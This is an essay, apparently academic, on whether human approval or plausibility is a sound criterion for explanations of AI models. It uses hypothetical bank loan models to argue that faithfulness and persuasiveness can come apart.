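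Hindsight is a particular problem for ratings because raters usually know the model's output before they read the explanation. Trout illustrates how easily people think of a reason once they are told a result. A colleague who is told that people are more likely to help someone in need when more bystanders are present will explain why this is obvious, though the real finding was the opposite. Researchers could use a similar control by showing some raters an explanation of the output the model did not give. If both explanations get good ratings, the ratings are weak evidence about the model.

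Ylikoski agrees that the feeling of understanding is unreliable, but objects that Trout cites no studies specifically about explanation and that other researchers dispute the general overconfidence effect. Rozenblit and Keil's results don't depend on that general effect, so they are better evidence against the third premise.

Some philosophers defend the feeling of understanding. In the volume that de Regt and colleagues introduce, Stephen Grimm argues that it is reliable provided the person's background beliefs are accurate. This is a reasonable defence, but raters can have accurate beliefs about lending and inaccurate ones about the bank's model. The explanation that mentions income will feel right to them because of what they know about lending.

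In a *Discussion Note* (2004), De Regt answers Trout by defending a pragmatic conception of understanding, though he thinks the feeling of understanding has no epistemic function. De Regt (2015) identifies understanding with skill in using a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory need not be true, which leaves room for idealised models and, by extension, for surrogate models that are wrong in some details. According to the review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences.

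This is a good reply to Trout, but it doesn't save the third premise. If understanding is a skill, we should test it by having people use it, as in forward simulation, instead of asking whether they have it. One correct prediction isn't enough either. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe how Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most probable, then gave a verbal explanation whose mistake would have been exposed only by slight variants of the problem, for which it would have produced wrong answers.

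Self-reports can probably be improved. The British Psychological Society describes nine studies in which a specific kind of brief reflection made people less overconfident, without their having to write out an explanation. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends that scientists expose their own illusions with tools such as preregistration, which means committing to a plan or prediction before seeing the data. A rater could likewise write down what they expect the model to do with a changed input, see the result, and only then rate the explanation.

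### One explanation for two models

Even people who judged their own understanding perfectly could approve a false explanation. Suppose one bank's model approves everyone who earns more than £40,000, and another bank's model approves everyone from certain postcodes. An applicant who earns £60,000 and lives in one of those postcodes gets a loan from both. Both banks give the explanation "approved because of high income", which is true of the income model and false of the postcode model.

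A rater who sees only the application, the decision and the explanation has the same information in both cases:

rating = r(application, decision, explanation)

The contents of the brackets are the same across the banks, so the ratings can favour the true explanation only by chance, as with PASTA's scorer and the two dog classifiers. Human approval is therefore not enough to make something a good explanation of the model.

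The two models are not equivalent just because they made the same decision about this applicant. A nurse who earns £30,000 and lives in one of the favoured postcodes would get a loan from only one of the banks. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a related assumption behind many faithfulness tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Even by this standard, the banks' models reason differently, because they make different predictions about the nurse.

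Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and that for similar reasons nobody can supply correct explanations to compare it with. They also rule out human highlights and other human-provided labels, because these reflect what a model *should* do, and we also need to explain its wrong outputs.

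The claim about people who understand the model is too strong, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 without knowing how to factorise 8,633. Likewise, a rater who can submit altered applications can lower the income to £20,000, see that the postcode model still approves the loan, and reject the explanation without understanding the rest of the model.

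The best reply to the loan example is to let raters check the explanation against the model by altering applications and seeing how the decisions change. This changes what their approval means, because most of the evidence comes from the altered applications, which a program could also submit. People may still be better at choosing what to alter, since a program that varied only income and age would not reveal the postcode's role.

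Jacovi and Goldberg's rule holds for raters who cannot run such checks, including those whose ratings trained R3 and PASTA. People can still take part in some tests of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, in which people give predictions instead of opinions, as a way to test how well an explanation reproduces a model's decisions.

### A true explanation can look wrong

If the postcode bank corrected its explanation to "approved because of postcode", raters would probably like it less. They would be right that a postcode is a poor reason to lend, but that is a fault in the model. A true account of a model that reasons badly should look wrong, as it did when LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". Approval is therefore not necessary for a good explanation either, and anyone who keeps only approved explanations will discard the ones that reveal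 a model's faults.

The natural reply is that researchers should ask whether an explanation is readable, not whether it gives a good reason. A rater can find "approved because of postcode" clear and still object to it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of plausibility as a standard in explainable AI (XAI), gives the example of a model that distinguishes bees from flies. A heatmap alone leaves people to guess which feature the model used. Adding text that names the feature makes the explanation much easier to understand, even if the feature is a flower, which is a bad reason to identify a bee.

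This reply works if raters distinguish the two questions, which depends on the wording. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can be about a device's mechanism or about how to use it, and that people may answer the easier question. A rater who agrees that an explanation "shows how the model works" may mean only that they know what to do with the model's output. It would be safer to ask "According to this explanation, what did the model use?" and check the answer, because a rater who has read the explanation correctly can answer "postcode" whatever their opinion of the bank.

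### Choosing what persuades

Misleading ratings do more harm when researchers use them to choose among explanations, because the researchers then select for whatever the raters liked. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), a position paper, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. If users have a mistaken idea of the model, they may rate an explanation more highly because it shares their mistake.

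Herman expects researchers to publish the methods that do best with users and others to build on them, so a preference for persuasive explanations could spread through the field without anyone intending or noticing it. Herman offers no data, but steering RISE entirely by PASTA's predicted ratings later made the heatmap much less faithful for one of two images.

Herman suggests that researchers first fit the most accurate explanation available, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and only then adapt it to people, for example by removing everything below level 10. If the full tree reproduces 98% of the model's decisions and the shortened one 90%, making the tree readable has reduced its accuracy by 8 percentage points. Users can then decide whether that loss is acceptable, whereas a single score for "interpretability" would hide it.

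Another of Herman's proposals makes the user's influence explicit with a penalty:

C × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 0.9 chance of repaying, while the user expects 0.5. If we add this penalty to the squared difference between the explanation and the model, the best value for the explanation is (0.9 + 0.5C) / (1 + C), which is 0.9 when C is 0, 0.82 when C is 0.25 and 0.7 when C is 1. The formula shows how far the explanation has moved towards the user's belief. Herman acknowledges that it can't account for influences nobody has thought to include, and that information about users' knowledge is expensive to collect.

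Fürnkranz and others question many researchers' assumption that people prefer short explanations, which fits with Herman's view of simplification as a persuasive device. They argue that, other things being equal, people may find longer rules more convincing. For example, "high income, steady job and no missed payments" sounds like a better reason to lend than "high income", even if the model used only income. In an online study with about 3,000 judgements, they found no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. Yet longer rules slowed people down in the experiments with aliens. The length of an explanation may therefore be a fair measure of the effort of reading it but a poor guide to whether people will approve of it.

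The strongest defence against Herman's argument is to use approval only as a tie-breaker among equally faithful explanations. If "approved because income exceeds £40,000" and a chart of the same rule are both true of the model, the bank should use whichever one people prefer. But two explanations can pass the same test of faithfulness without being equally faithful. Suppose a model decides by postcode, and income would lead to the same decision for 950 of 1,000 applicants. If the bank accepts any explanation that reproduces at least 95% of the model's decisions, explanations based on income and postcode both pass, and raters will choose income, even though it gives the wrong decision for the other 50 applicants.

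*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites studies showing that this can happen. The studies produced explanations that scored high on faithfulness but differed greatly in how fair they made a model look. In one study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, such explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions. A tie-breaker is safe only if the faithfulness test includes enough cases like the nurse's, where the candidate explanations disagree.

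### Plausibility and better decisions

Plausibility is a popular criterion. According to a review cited in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, 68 of 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria surveyed. The critique answers six common reasons for using it:

| Reason for wanting plausible explanations | Answer |
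|---|---|
| People understand them | True, but people can also understand implausible ones |
| They make the model transparent | Only faithfulness does that |
| They increase trust | They increase trust in single outputs, including wrong ones, which can destroy trust in the whole system |
| We judge people's explanations this way | A model decides differently from a person, so human reasons are not the correct answer |
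| They show that the model learned what people know | That is a merit of the model, not of the explanation method |
| They suggest that the output is right | Only if the method gives less plausible explanations for wrong outputs |

The argument about transparency doesn't fully support its conclusion that plausibility can't indicate faithfulness. Its premise is that, for a given explanation, plausibility depends only on people and faithfulness only on the model. But two thermometers in the same room can have unrelated errors at any given temperature, and each is still a good guide to the other's reading because both respond to the room. Similarly, if models usually reason as people do, plausible explanations will more often be faithful. Whether they do has to be measured, and the correlations in PASTA's data were close to zero.

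The argument about trust is more original because it assumes that explanations are already reasonably faithful. It therefore also applies to the tie-breaker. The critique proves that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, a person and an AI together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a doctor 70%, and the doctor's accuracy is the same whether or not the AI is right. If explanations lead the doctor to accept 60% of the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, their joint accuracy is

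0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 76%

This is a weighted average of 80% and 70%, so it can never exceed 80%. More plausible explanations would only move it closer to the AI's own accuracy. If the doctor instead accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones, joint accuracy is

0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) + 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.7) = 86%

The theorem assumes that acceptance depends on plausibility. Doctors also look at the patient, which may help them reject wrong suggestions even when every explanation seems equally plausible. The theorem is a reason not to rely on the explanation alone, but it doesn't prove that plausible explanations can't help.

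The critique's definition of "misleading" is broad, since it covers any plausible explanation of a wrong output, even if the explanation is true. If the income model approves a loan because of a high income and the borrower later defaults, the explanation was plausible and true, but the decision turned out badly. It is reasonable to want users to notice bad decisions, but a faithful explanation won't always help them do so.

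The critique concedes that plausible explanations can help people understand and trust an output, and that optimising a model for plausibility may teach it to use features more like those people use. It also accepts plausibility as an intermediate measure, since researchers could favour methods whose explanations look better when the AI is right than when it is wrong. In a test of 16 methods on brain tumour scans, a measure of this kind gave correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

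This proposal depends on the explanations being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine heatmaps that look sensible only when the output is right. These would score extremely well on the new measure, even though the words they highlight are random.

A defender of approval could answer that many users want support for a decision more than an account of the model. This is often true of hospital coders and may be true of a loan officer who only wants to know whether the applicant is likely to repay. For the loan officer, a high income is relevant evidence even if the model ignored it. But the people affected by the decision can have different needs. A rejected applicant who reads "income too low" may spend a year looking for a better-paid job, and the postcode model will reject them again. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and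 believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge's belief has legal consequences.

Even when users only need support, their decisions are a better measure of whether they got it than their approval is. Researchers can check whether loan officers make better decisions with an explanation. In the food experiment, the explanation that people preferred made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

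### Definition, evidence or constraint

Whether these objections succeed depends on the role given to human judgement. It can define a good explanation, provide evidence of something else, or be a requirement that an explanation must meet in addition to being faithful.

It is consistent to define a good explanation as one that people approve of. Under that definition, "approved because of high income" is equally good for both banks. But calling it good no longer implies anything about either model, so a regulator couldn't use good explanations to find out which bank discriminates by postcode. The two bank examples count most strongly against approval when it is used as a definition, because they show that people can approve of false explanations and reject true ones.

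Approval can be valuable evidence, depending on how often models reason sensibly. In a hypothetical set of 400 loan models, 360 use income and 40 use postcode, and an explanation method names the right factor three times in four. Raters approve every explanation that names income and reject every one that names postcode.

| | Method says "income" (approved) | Method says "postcode" (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
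| 360 income models | 270 | 90 |
| 40 postcode models | 10 | 30 |

Of the 280 approved explanations, 270 (96%) are true, compared with 75% of all explanations. Approval is good evidence here, although the raters know nothing about any particular model. If half the models used postcode, only 75% of the approved explanations would be true, and approval would add no information. Nobody can tell from the ratings which case applies.

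Even in the favourable case, a bank that kept only the approved explanations would discard all 30 that correctly identify a postcode model. Approval is therefore weakest as evidence about the models that most need investigation. It is weaker still under the kind of selection Herman describes, because a method that learns to output "income" every time will always be approved, whatever the models use.

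Most of the objections don't rule out using human judgement as a constraint, with explanations required only to be readable enough to pass. The constraint rests on the claim that a true explanation is of little use to people who can't read it. It doesn't assume that a readable explanation is true, so the example of one explanation for two models doesn't affect it. A minimum standard also creates less pressure to persuade than ranking explanations by their ratings, because an explanation that people can already read gains nothing from becoming more appealing.

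The constraint must concern whether people can read the explanation, not whether they agree with it. If a bank required raters to find every reason acceptable, it would reject the explanation "approved because of postcode" and leave the model unchanged. Disagreement with the reason should instead constrain the model, as when Lage and Doshi-Velez let users reject a code from a concept. If people object to lending by postcode, the bank can remove postcodes from the model's inputs, then use altered applications to check that no other input has taken their place.
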